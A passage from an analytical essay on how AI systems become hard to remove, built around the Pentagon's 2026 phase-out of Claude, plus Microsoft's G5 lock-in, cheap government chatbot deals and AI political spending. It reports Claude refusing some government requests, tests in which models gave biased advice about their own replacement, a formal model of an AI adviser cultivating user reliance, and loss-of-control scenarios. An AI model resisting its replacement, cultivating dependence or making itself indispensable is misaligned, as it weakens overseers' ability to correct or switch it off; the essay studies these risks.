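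The Pentagon's reliance on a single model seems to have come mostly from Anthropic's early start and the quality of its product, so there is no need to assume that Anthropic cultivated this dependence, though it wanted the government's business and offered Claude to agencies at a token price. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations with Anthropic, blamed his own department, calling it a mistake to have been "solely reliant on one model", as reported by Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, unlike the mechanics in Crozier's tobacco factories, who hid the repair manuals.

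### The two restrictions

Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. They did not allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon finds and attacks targets without a human decision. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits and could not see how the Pentagon used the model.

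In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform, and officials asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses." The Pentagon was pressing four leading AI companies for similar terms, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

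Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to make lethal decisions on its own. He also thought AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If so, a promise to stay within the law would not protect people much. He accepted that military decisions belonged to the Pentagon, but said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree to the new terms.

The Pentagon held that the law and elected leaders should set the limits on military action, and that no supplier should have a veto. Michael said Anthropic had suggested in December that officials could call the company for permission if they needed an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to it. An officer planning an operation has reason to worry about a tool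 whose maker might object halfway through, especially if the network has no other tool like it.

Michael also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a war. Judge Lin found no evidence that it could. Once the Pentagon had installed a model, Anthropic could not change it, switch it off or read what staff typed. The government's lawyers later argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version. That worry is about information control, because the Pentagon can test a new version but can't fully check what its developer trained it to do. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other AI model of its kind.

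### The order to remove it

On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. He said that if it refused, he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label that bars a supplier from sensitive government systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon could hardly regard the company as both a threat to national security and essential to it. The second threat suggests that officials valued Claude highly, though Hegseth also said he had many other suppliers.

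Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Some civilian agencies blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. Trump gave the Pentagon and other agencies that used Anthropic's products up to six months to stop.

Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. The next day, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close". They did not reach a deal, and the Pentagon announced the designation on 5 March. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (Toropin, 2026) calls this step unprecedented.

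Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, then gave the military and its contractors 180 days to remove all Anthropic products from defence work. She told officials to start with the most critical systems, such as those for nuclear weapons and missile defence, according to The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). CBS News reports that only Davies could grant exemptions, and that she would consider them only for mission-critical work with no workable alternative.

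### What switching involved

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that "it's simple to swap out the models." Most of the difficulty in replacing Claude came from what people had built around it and from the approvals that any replacement needed.

Maven, for example, used prompts and automated workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In a Reuters report that Air Force Times carried in March, a person familiar with Maven said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software. Other developers expected to lose agents they had made to search large amounts of data.

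A replacement also needed security approval before it could run on a classified network. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaced an existing one. Another contractor said only that it could take months.

Staff then had to learn how the new model behaved, and those who had built the most elaborate workflows had the most to relearn. Kahn, who studies people's tendency to trust machines too much, said experienced users had learned where Claude tended to go wrong. She worried that they would keep checking for those mistakes while the new model made different ones.

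Contractors first had to find out where they were using Claude. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) explains that software companies often build on one another's products, so a customer may not know that an application relies on Claude.

The people who gave these estimates had different reasons to make the switch sound easy or hard.

| Part of the switch | Estimate | Who gave it | Possible interest |
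|---|---|---|---|
| Installing another model | "Simple" | A source close to Palantir | Palantir had Maven contracts to protect |
| Rebuilding workflows | Parts of Maven's software | A person familiar with Maven | Unknown |
| Recertifying systems | 12 to 18 months | Joe Saunders | Sold to the government and had helped the military adopt chatbots |
| Retraining people | No figure, but a risk of missed errors | Lauren Kahn | No obvious financial stake, but studies this risk |

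Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, estimated that it would take over a month just to begin moving away from the Anthropic products in use against Iran (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). He had little reason to exaggerate the difficulty, since he had to carry out the order.

Maven switched models much faster than Saunders had estimated. On 10 September, a little over six months after the order, Michael said Maven had moved to other models "months ago". Saunders may still have been right about the usual process, since the Pentagon could have hurried its reviews or treated the new models as changes to a system it had already approved. His estimate also assumed a completely new system, but the Pentagon kept Maven.

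### Staff who waited for a reversal

Many of the people who had to carry out the order disliked it. One IT contractor told Reuters that the Pentagon's career technology staff hated the decision because they had only just got military users comfortable with AI. The contractor also thought Claude was the best model available and said xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question.

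A Pentagon technologist said some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to build workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to delay, hoping Anthropic and the government would settle before the deadline. Contractors had to decide whether to commit to another supplier or remove Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly.

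Waiting made sense for each team individually. A team that needs two months to rebuild a workflow can wait for the first four months of a six-month phase-out, and if the dispute ends in that time, it never has to do the work. But if every team waits, they will all need engineers and security reviewers at the same time, and the organization may miss its deadline even though each team planned to meet it.

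These staff had a stake in keeping Claude, but they were a weak dependent constituency because they could only delay its removal. Their number is unknown because Reuters spoke to only some of them, mostly anonymously. One official said people were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this". *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*, by Rozouvan and Barton, reports that the Marine Corps told Janes on 20 March that it would not use Claude in Maven.

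The Pentagon's own paperwork also caused delay. Hegseth's original six-month deadline was 27 August. Davies's March memo moved it to 2 September, and a nearly identical memo of 2 April moved it to 29 September. The April memo left out the description of Anthropic as an unacceptable supply chain risk, perhaps because Lin had suspended the designation a week earlier. The Air Force took until 21 May to issue its own order, which was less than a page long. Breaking Defense found no explanation for the delay.

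### What happened in September

In June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved by 10 September and that he expected to finish by the end of the month. In early October the BBC learned that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools and moved to other models, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

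Michael said the change had "been great". He said Maven's users much preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok far faster than both. He had led the failed negotiations and written the memo that called Anthropic a threat, so he had reason to present the replacements favourably. His comments don't contradict the contractor's complaint about Grok, since a model can be both fast and inconsistent. The 90 percent figure measures how much work had moved. It leaves out staff time, payments to contractors and any work the Pentagon did less well during the change.

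The government made an important exception. In April, after the ban, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model offered for defensive cybersecurity work. By June the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Defense Department, was using it. That month Trump issued a memorandum ordering agencies to end contracts with companies that restrict how the government uses their AI. The memorandum allows limited waivers for pressing needs, and Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (2026) reports that Mythos could qualify for one.

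Claude was therefore useful and expensive to replace, but not indispensable for most of its work. A determined government could remove it in about seven months, during a war and against the advice of many of its own specialists. The director of Crozier's tobacco factory backed down because he expected a strike that would paralyse the plant. Pentagon staff could slow the removal, but they had no comparable threat.

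The Pentagon also had advantages that other customers may lack. OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, so the Pentagon had a willing replacement supplier almost at once. The phase-out gave the military time to test the replacement, and Anthropic could not switch off the copies of Claude already in use. Removing Claude overnight in February would have been much harder, because the classified networks might have had no other large language model to use instead.

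### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. The first, from 2010, lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier when "an adversary" might sabotage a sensitive military system. The second, from 2018, covers federal agencies more generally and refers to "any person" instead, which makes it easier to apply to an American company.

Lin heard the case under the older law. On 26 March she suspended the designation and Trump's order to the agencies, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. Her evidence included the memo in which Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

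An appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, heard the case under the 2018 law and on 8 April refused to suspend that designation. According to MeriTalk, the judges thought the risk of courts managing how the military obtains AI during a war outweighed the risk of financial harm to one company.

The same court upheld the exclusion on 25 September by two votes to one. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and that Claude had refused requests from government users more than once. The dispute over a military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important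 operations. Katsas concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its opinions about AI. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

The wording of the two laws explains only part of the disagreement between Lin and Katsas. They also judged the Pentagon's motives differently and drew different lessons from Claude's refusals. Lin looked at a 2025 case in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC was using the ordinary commercial version, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

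On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. The case was still under way in mid-November, according to Krumins and Ligon (2026) in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

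Neither lawsuit was likely to keep Claude on the Pentagon's networks. Even when Lin suspended the designation, she left the Pentagon free to switch to other suppliers by lawful means. Anthropic was mainly concerned about its other business. Hegseth had at first forbidden military contractors to do any business with the company, though the Pentagon later narrowed the ban to defence work. Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures could cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars in 2026. The government did not rebut these figures, but they are forecasts Anthropic made to support its own lawsuit.

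Even if Anthropic eventually wins, the Pentagon will have little reason to return to Claude. Its staff have rebuilt their workflows around other models, so the difficulty of switching now favours OpenAI and xAI, as it once favoured Claude.

### The Pentagon still depends on AI

The government removed one supplier but did not try to work without AI. The closest it came was when some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand, with tools such as Microsoft Excel, as one official told Reuters in March. The official thought this was wasteful, but it shows that people could still do at least some of the work themselves, more slowly, a few months after Claude had become a routine tool.

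They may find it harder next time, because the Pentagon is encouraging its staff to use AI more. Trump's June memorandum aims to speed up adoption across national security agencies. One official told Vincent that team members had to run their work through AI at least once before bringing it into the official's office, partly to make them learn.

Others still have much less AI at work than they want. Another official pays for Claude privately and claimed to do in 20 minutes at home what takes four hours on government systems. The official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, which did not let staff build agents or connect the system to their email, so the difference doesn't measure what the Pentagon lost by removing Claude.

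Michael's remedy for relying on one model is to use several, which should make it easier to drop any of them. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement lawyer at George Washington University, told Breaking Defense that dependence on single suppliers is a continuing problem throughout government. But if all its models shared a flaw, the Pentagon would still need people who can do the work by hand, as would the hospital with five interchangeable suppliers.

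## How AI companies build support through cheap access, local jobs and political spending

The Pentagon came to rely on Claude mostly because Anthropic arrived before its competitors. But AI companies also deliberately try to win over customers, local governments and politicians by offering discounts, promising jobs and giving money to candidates. Much of this is ordinary business. It makes AI harder to remove only if someone would lose something they need or value. For example, a mayor who needs a company's taxes to pay teachers has a more lasting reason to defend it than one who only attended its ribbon-cutting.

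### Microsoft's free security upgrades

The best-documented precedent comes from office software. In 2021, after Russian hackers exploited a flaw in a Microsoft product to steal documents from federal agencies, the Biden administration asked large technology companies to help improve the government's security. Microsoft pledged $150 million in technical services. According to a 2024 ProPublica investigation, it also gave agencies up to a year of free access to its most advanced security tools, which were part of a licence called G5, and sent consultants to install them.

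Microsoft's sales staff had tried for years to sell the G5 licence, which costs nearly 60 percent more than the G3 licence many federal employees had. Former employees said they expected agencies to start paying once the tools were in place, because removing them would be slow and expensive. "It was explicit that this was the end game," said one who had worked inside the Defense Department. Sales staff also advised agencies to save money by cancelling competitors' products that did the same things. Former salespeople said every part of the Defense Department that accepted the offer later paid for the upgrade, as did many civilian agencies.

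A hypothetical example shows why a supplier can profit from offering a free year. Suppose the upgrade costs $60 a year per employee, and a rival's tools do the same job for $40. An agency with neither product would buy the rival's. But if the agency already has the upgrade, and reinstalling the rival's tools and retraining staff would cost $50 per employee, the $20 annual saving would take two and a half years to cover the cost of switching. Managers who plan only two budgets ahead will keep the more expensive product.

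The consultants may have mattered more than the price. Earlier in 2021 Microsoft had offered agencies a free one-year trial of a single auditing tool, and fewer accepted than the company had hoped. Karan Sondhi, a former Microsoft salesperson, said agencies often don't use free software because installing it and retraining staff are so much trouble. The consultants in the second offer spared agencies that trouble, but an agency would face it again if it wanted to leave.

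Microsoft replied that its "sole goal" had been to support an urgent request from the administration, that agencies were free to use other suppliers, and that customers kept the tools because they worked well. The White House did ask for help, and the Defense Department says it tested several companies' products before it paid. Most of the former employees spoke anonymously, and Sondhi, who said the offer got the government "hooked" on Microsoft's cloud service, now works for a competitor. But ProPublica interviewed eight people involved, and a company can want both to protect its customers and to keep them from leaving. Getting agencies to drop rival products fits the definition of cultivated dependence, because it removed the alternatives they could have gone back to.

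Some procurement lawyers thought the offer might have broken rules against gifts from contractors, although one knew of no earlier case that applied the rules this way. The Federal Trade Commission later opened an antitrust investigation that covered Microsoft's bundling, according to Android Authority's *Microsoft faces FTC investigation for reeling in federal contracts with freebies* (2024). Microsoft denied wrongdoing.

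### AI for a dollar

In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the federal government, announced that each agency could buy ChatGPT for $1, under an agreement it called the first of its kind (GSA, 2025). Anthropic then offered Claude for $1, Google offered Gemini for 47 cents, and xAI offered Grok for 42 cents.

ChatGPT's business version had previously cost the government $191 a year for each user, a GSA spokesperson says in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. At that rate, an agency with 1,000 users would have paid $191,000 a year. The new price was nominal by comparison.

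Companies often sell below cost to attract customers, and a cheap trial can help the buyer too. Laura Stanton, who was running GSA's purchasing arm, said agencies had wanted to try the technology before committing to a long procurement. An agency that tries four chatbots for a year should have a much better idea of whether to buy one and which to choose.

Jessica Tillipman, a procurement lawyer who has warned about depending on a single supplier, thinks the agencies gave up their bargaining power. In a March 2026 paper, she argued that the real costs come later, once staff have built habits around a product, and that agencies should settle renewal terms while they can still walk away. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* reports that she doubts the deals create a technical barrier to switching products, but thinks people will stay because moving is a nuisance. She said she would "weep"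 if she had to destroy her own Claude account, with all her projects in it. A ProPublica reporter who had worked on the Microsoft investigation drew the same comparison and advised agencies to be wary of free offers.

The three most popular deals were due to expire on 30 September 2026. Their suppliers did different things.

| Product | Price from 2025 | What happened in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
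| ChatGPT | $1 per agency | 50 percent off usage-based prices until the end of 2028 |
| Claude | $1 per agency | A one-month extension, then 40 percent off usage-based prices |
| Gemini | $0.47 per agency | Two extensions of the old deal, the second until 28 February 2027 |

Under usage-based pricing, an agency pays for the amount of text the model reads and writes. According to GSA, the new ChatGPT agreement has no minimum order and no access fee. FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* reports that OpenAI also waived a monthly charge of $15 per user. An agency that barely uses ChatGPT will therefore pay very little, but one that uses it throughout its work will pay far more than a dollar and may not know the amount until the bill arrives. FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) cites analysts who say such costs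 are hard to predict, partly because a few heavy users can account for much of the total.

Prices rose for two of the three products, but the suppliers did not simply charge captive customers the old list price. Competition may have helped limit the increases. Google's distributor had said that customers would have to renew at a price per user, but *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026) found the 47-cent deal still running in November. An agency unhappy with its ChatGPT bill could at least try Gemini for a few months. The lack of a minimum order also makes leaving easier, since the agency can stop paying as soon as it stops using the product.

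The clearest sign of dependence so far comes from the Department of Health and Human Services, which gave Claude to its whole workforce in December 2025. In October 2026, with the dollar deal about to end, it announced it would award Anthropic a temporary contract without open competition. The department argued in its notice that only Claude could meet its needs, which included chat, drafting and summarizing documents. In FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026), Tillipman summed up the department's reasoning as "this is going to be a pain, so let's just keep it going" and said it was in effect admitting its dependence.

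Other chatbots can clearly summarize documents too. The Food and Drug Administration, which is part of the same department, had already begun moving its chatbot, Elsa, from Claude to Gemini because of the government's dispute with Anthropic. But the department may have wanted to avoid a gap in service, since it had less than two weeks left on the old deal and planned an open competition later. That competition will be a better test of the cheap year's effect. The year will have worked as a trial if Claude wins on price and quality, but more like Microsoft's offer if the department writes the requirements around what its staff already use.

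### How much the government uses AI

GSA says its AI agreements have given about 3.5 million federal employees access to AI tools and saved $1.4 billion. Neither number shows how many people would miss the tools if they lost them. OpenAI counted more than a million government users in August, including state and local staff. GSA's savings figure depends on what agencies would otherwise have bought. If an agency would have bought 100 subscriptions but got 1,000 for a dollar, it saved about the price of 100.

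The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agencies for the president, publishes a list of federal AI uses. The 2025 list contains 3,611 uses, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The list leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. GovExec reports a 105 percent rise from 1,757 uses in 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the rise at 69 percent, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,140.

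Even the lower figure exaggerates the change. NASA went from 18 reported uses of AI to 425, but according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, a NASA spokeswoman said the agency was reporting more of its research and its actual use had not changed much. Other agencies still added about 1,000 uses between them.

The list covers ideas, trials and finished systems. Where agencies reported a stage, nearly 60 percent of uses were still in testing or had not begun. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* counts 1,818 uses as deployed or in trials, about half of the total. About 9 percent of uses had been retired, so agencies do give up AI tools, though some may have replaced one AI tool with another.

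A simple count treats a small experiment and a chatbot for 10,000 employees as one use each. The 445 uses that agencies call "high-impact" probably matter more here, because decisions about people's benefits, health or legal rights may rest on them. Nearly half are at the Department of Veterans Affairs, where they include summaries of patients' medical data and a system that answers telephone calls. A hospital would notice the loss of such a system much sooner than NASA would notice losing a research tool. Brookings found that agencies had not provided all the required information about how they were managing risks for more than 85 percent of the high-impact uses already in operation. Without that information, outsiders will find it hard to judge whether a system is worth keeping.

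Brookings also found that contractors had helped develop 72 percent of the deployed uses for which agencies gave details, compared with about half of those not yet deployed. Newer projects may rely more on government staff, or agencies may be able to build a trial version on their own but not a finished one. If the second explanation is right, many agencies could not easily do a supplier's work themselves.

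### Data centres and the places that host them

Companies that build data centres promise jobs, but most of those jobs end when construction does. When OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a $500 billion building programme, in January 2025, they said it would create hundreds of thousands of American jobs. State officials expected Meta's planned $10 billion data centre in Richland Parish, Louisiana, to employ about 5,000 construction workers at the peak and create 500 permanent jobs, or one for every $20 million invested. In Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, the legislature's auditors reported in 2024 that a typical data centre employs about 50 people full time, after as many as 1,500 at the height of construction.

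Those 50 people would lose their jobs if the data centre closed, but they are too few to decide an election. Construction workers are a larger group, and their unions often support new projects. But they gain from building new data centres, so they have little reason to care whether an existing one stays open.

Local taxes create a stronger dependence. In Loudoun County, Virginia, data centres supplied about 31 percent of local revenue, according to the same auditors. If the data centres closed, the county would have to raise other taxes or cut services, so homeowners and parents who have never used a chatbot would have something to lose. But the county depends on the buildings and their equipment. It would collect the same taxes if the computers held bank records, so it has no reason to defend any particular model or AI company.

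The gains are also too local for political engineering. A data centre pays most of its local taxes to one county but may raise electricity bills across a region. Residents also object to the noise, the demand for water and the loss of farmland. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks this opposition, counted $64 billion of American projects blocked or delayed by March 2025, and another $98 billion in the following three months. Local opposition was not always the sole cause. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against a large project after residents packed its public meetings. That November, Democrats won two seats on the commission that regulates Georgia's electricity companies, after a campaign about rising bills in which data centres were a major issue.

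Companies have responded with better terms. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay rates high enough to cover the cost of its data centres' electricity and not to ask towns for property tax reductions. The promise may win goodwill, and it also gives a town more tax revenue to lose if the data centre closes. Opponents have their best chance while a data centre is still a proposal, because few people depend on it. Once its taxes have helped pay for schools for ten years, opponents will face the same difficulty as someone trying to abolish an old pension.

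### Money for candidates

AI companies and their investors also spend heavily on elections. The largest political group, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants one set of national rules for AI instead of separate rules in each state. Its organizers modeled it on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's group, which spent about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024. Brown lost, but the spending may not have decided the race, because he was a Democrat in a state that Donald Trump won easily.

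On the other side, Public First Action, led by a former Republican congressman and a former Democratic one, supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026, arguing that AI needs more oversight than it has. Critics say that rules based on the practices of a large, careful company would suit Anthropic better than its smaller competitors. Both claims could be true. Similarly, Leading the Future's donors may sincerely believe that 50 sets of state rules would slow useful research and also expect to profit from avoiding them. This kind of spending is legal, and companies have an interest in the laws that govern them.

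Leading the Future's first named target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law and was running for Congress. Some of the advertisements against him focused on his former job at Palantir, which supplies software to immigration authorities, and had little to do with AI. Fairshake had also rarely mentioned cryptocurrency in its advertisements. A group with this much money would presumably have appealed directly to voters' support for AI if they were eager to defend it.

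Counting winning candidates doesn't reliably show what political spending achieves, because a group can improve its record by supporting candidates who were going to win anyway. And as with weapons contracts, the group's greatest success might be keeping a bill from being introduced.

Campaign money may make a politician dependent on a donor, or afraid of one, but it doesn't make them dependent on AI, and another donor can offer an alternative. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) makes a similar distinction in its list of ways governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI. It classes the companies' political influence as reversible and society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse. This classification is a judgement, and Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of advanced AI. It still seems reasonable,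 because a company can spend $100 million on one election and nothing on the next, but an agency that has cut its clerks can't get them back as quickly.

The two also reinforce each other. Barnett expects companies to lobby against restraint and, if they can, to use their own AI systems to influence public opinion. A lobbyist for a product that millions of people use at work can tell legislators what their voters would lose without it, rather than relying only on donations.

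### Public opinion

After at least a year of cheap access, promised jobs and political advertising, AI companies had not created broad public demand for faster progress. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026, 64 percent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI is developing too fast, and only 8 percent said it is developing too slowly.

That majority might not help much if an AI system ever has to be removed. If Olson is right, it can still lose to a few companies, and the poll doesn't show how many of the 64 percent would vote on the issue. People can also rely on a product while disliking the industry behind it. A nurse who thinks AI is developing too fast may still object if the hospital takes away the tool that writes up her notes.

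Barnett points out that an international agreement could slow AI development by restricting the training of more powerful models, while people kept using the existing ones. The poll suggests that such a limit might be popular, but it is much weaker evidence of how people would react if a government had to switch off a system they used every day.

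## Which of these mechanisms AI could reproduce

People who lose something they rely on don't always fight for it, and sometimes they fight and fail. The table below compares ten cases from government and AI.

| What was protected | Mechanism | Was the dependence cultivated? | Who resisted removal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanics in the French tobacco factories | All three | Partly, by hiding manuals | The director expected a strike | He backed down |
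| Civil Aeronautics Board | Constituency | No sign of it | Most big airlines, unions, small towns | Closed in 1985 |
| USAID | Weak constituency | No sign of it | Staff, charities, contractors | Closed within months |
| TVA | Constituency, later indispensability | Yes | Colleges and farm lobby, later the valley's senators | Still operating |
| Hoover's position at the FBI | Information control and popularity | Yes | Hoover, and Nixon feared an uproar | Stayed until he died |
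| F-22 production | Constituency | Probably, by spreading suppliers | Machinists' union, defence committees | Ended at 187 aircraft |
| Military bases | Constituency | Mostly not | Towns and their members of Congress | About 120 major bases closed |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Constituency | Partly | Users | Restored in 2025, retired in 2026 |
| Claude at the Pentagon | Partial indispensability | Mostly not | Some staff, by delaying | Removed in about seven months |
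| Microsoft's G5 licence | High switching costs | Yes | No known attempt to remove it | Agencies began to pay |

The mechanics, the TVA and Hoover held out longest, and each had more than one mechanism of protection. Those with only a constituency to defend them eventually lost, although local opposition kept almost every major base open for a decade. A plausible explanation is that a government can outvote or compensate a constituency, but doing so isn't enough if the government also lacks a substitute or fears what the organization knows. Ten cases can't establish a rule, though, especially when people wrote about most of them because they were striking.

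### Who could use each mechanism

Developers, deployers and AI systems might each benefit from these mechanisms. In the next table, "observed" means something has happened in ordinary use, "tests" means researchers have seen it only in experiments, and "argued" means the case for it rests on reasoning.

| Mechanism | Developer | Deployer | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent constituency | Observed | Observed | Observed, but apparently unplanned |
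| Information control | Observed in mild forms | Observed in mild forms | Tests |
| Indispensability | Observed for a few months | Argued | Argued |

OpenAI gained a constituency of dependent users with GPT-4o, as did the company behind Replika with its companion app. Such a group can also appeal to people who would lose nothing themselves if the product were removed. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) found that GPT-4o's defenders gave public reasons, including accessibility and equality, as well as personal ones. Someone who never used the model might still care whether disabled people lose a tool.

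GPT-4o's manner won it defenders, but there's no evidence that the model was trying to win them. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, shows how an AI adviser could come to cultivate dependence even if its only reward were the user's approval. In the model, ε is the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. It changes after each message:

new ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

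Here η is how much each message builds reliance and δ is how much reliance fades between messages. If η is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, a person who starts at zero follows the advice 10 percent of the time after one message and 18.5 percent after two. The rate levels off at about 67 percent.

An adviser benefits from building reliance only later, so one that expects a short relationship does better by just answering the question. In Oberman's worked example, the best strategy includes cultivating reliance in sessions of 16 rounds but not in sessions of 15. That threshold depends on the numbers in the example, but more generally, the same reward could be harmless in a brief help-desk chat and cause trouble in an assistant that remembers its user for years. This is a mathematical result about an ideal adviser, and nobody has shown that a chatbot in ordinary use follows such a strategy.

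So far, information control exists only in mild forms. The Pentagon can't fully check what a developer has trained a new model to do, and OpenAI never published the share of its subscribers who used GPT-4o. Federal agencies, which deploy AI, left out required risk information for most of their high-impact systems. A company that stores millions of private conversations holds material that could embarrass politicians, but none of the cases here involves a company using such material as Hoover used his files. For AI systems themselves, the evidence comes from tests in which many models gave biased advice about their own replacement.

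Claude came closest to being indispensable, on the Pentagon's classified networks. Palantir's Maven software, which used Claude, may have been harder to replace. The Pentagon changed the model and kept Maven, which suggests that software connecting a model to an organization's data can outlast the model. But nobody tried to remove Maven, so we can only infer that it was indispensable. An AI system might also make itself indispensable by writing code that no human understands well enough to maintain, much as the mechanics did by hiding the manuals. None of the cases includes an example of this.

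### How AI differs from a government agency

Millions of people talk to a popular chatbot individually, and each can become attached to it. A shutdown affects all of them on the same day, so the first protest may be large. But the users are scattered and most lose little, so Olson would expect few to organize, and few of GPT-4o's users did. A company that has built its main product on one model, by contrast, has enough at stake to pay for a campaign by itself.

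Models are easy to copy, which makes a removal easier to order but harder to complete. An abolished agency loses its staff, and rebuilding it takes years. A developer that keeps a model's weights can bring the model back within days, so it risks less by switching the model off. Deleting a model leaves nothing like a closed ministry's empty building for outsiders to inspect, and nobody yet knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. Barnett points out that ordinary training creates many copies of a model on many chips, and that the weights of the top open models take up only about a terabyte. A model that took 10,000 chips or more to train may also run on a small cluster, which is much easier to hide.

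Rival AI models are close substitutes for one another, whereas few agencies have a competitor that could take over their work within a month. Having substitutes makes it easier to remove one model or supplier, but it doesn't help someone who wants to stop using AI for a task.

A model also has no budget or legal standing, so it can't sue, hire lobbyists or ask Congress for money. Its developer can do these things on its behalf, but only while the developer still wants to sell the model. Anthropic went to court over its business with the government, while OpenAI chose to retire GPT-4o because it had newer models to offer. No statute protects a model either, which should make it easier to remove, since agencies created by statute were safer in Lewis's data.

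### Arguments that AI will become hard to switch off

There are at least six reasons why a system might be hard to switch off:

- It gains power too fast for anyone to react.
- It gains power, or does harm, without anyone noticing.
- It runs in many places, so stopping one part achieves little.
- People depend on it.
- It or its owners fight back, with anything from lawyers to weapons.
- It keeps growing or copying itself.

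Dependence differs from the other mechanisms because people may leave a system on even when they all agree that they could stop it. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, describe a similar distinction that safety researchers make between active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines human control, and passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that an organization may keep the legal authority and physical access it needs to intervene, yet find intervention increasingly hard because it has no workable alternative to the system. This is entrenchment through dependence in Emerson's sense, and it doesn't require the AI system to resist.

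In 2023, some people concerned about AI safety expected the first pressure against switching AI off to come as much from emotional dependence and concern for AI welfare as from economic need. The evidence since partly supports them. Lai found that about twice as many posts about GPT-4o showed emotional attachment as showed dependence on it for work, and Anthropic now interviews its models about their retirement. But attachment kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for only six more months, and Pentagon staff delayed giving up Claude mainly because they had work to finish and thought it was the best tool for it.

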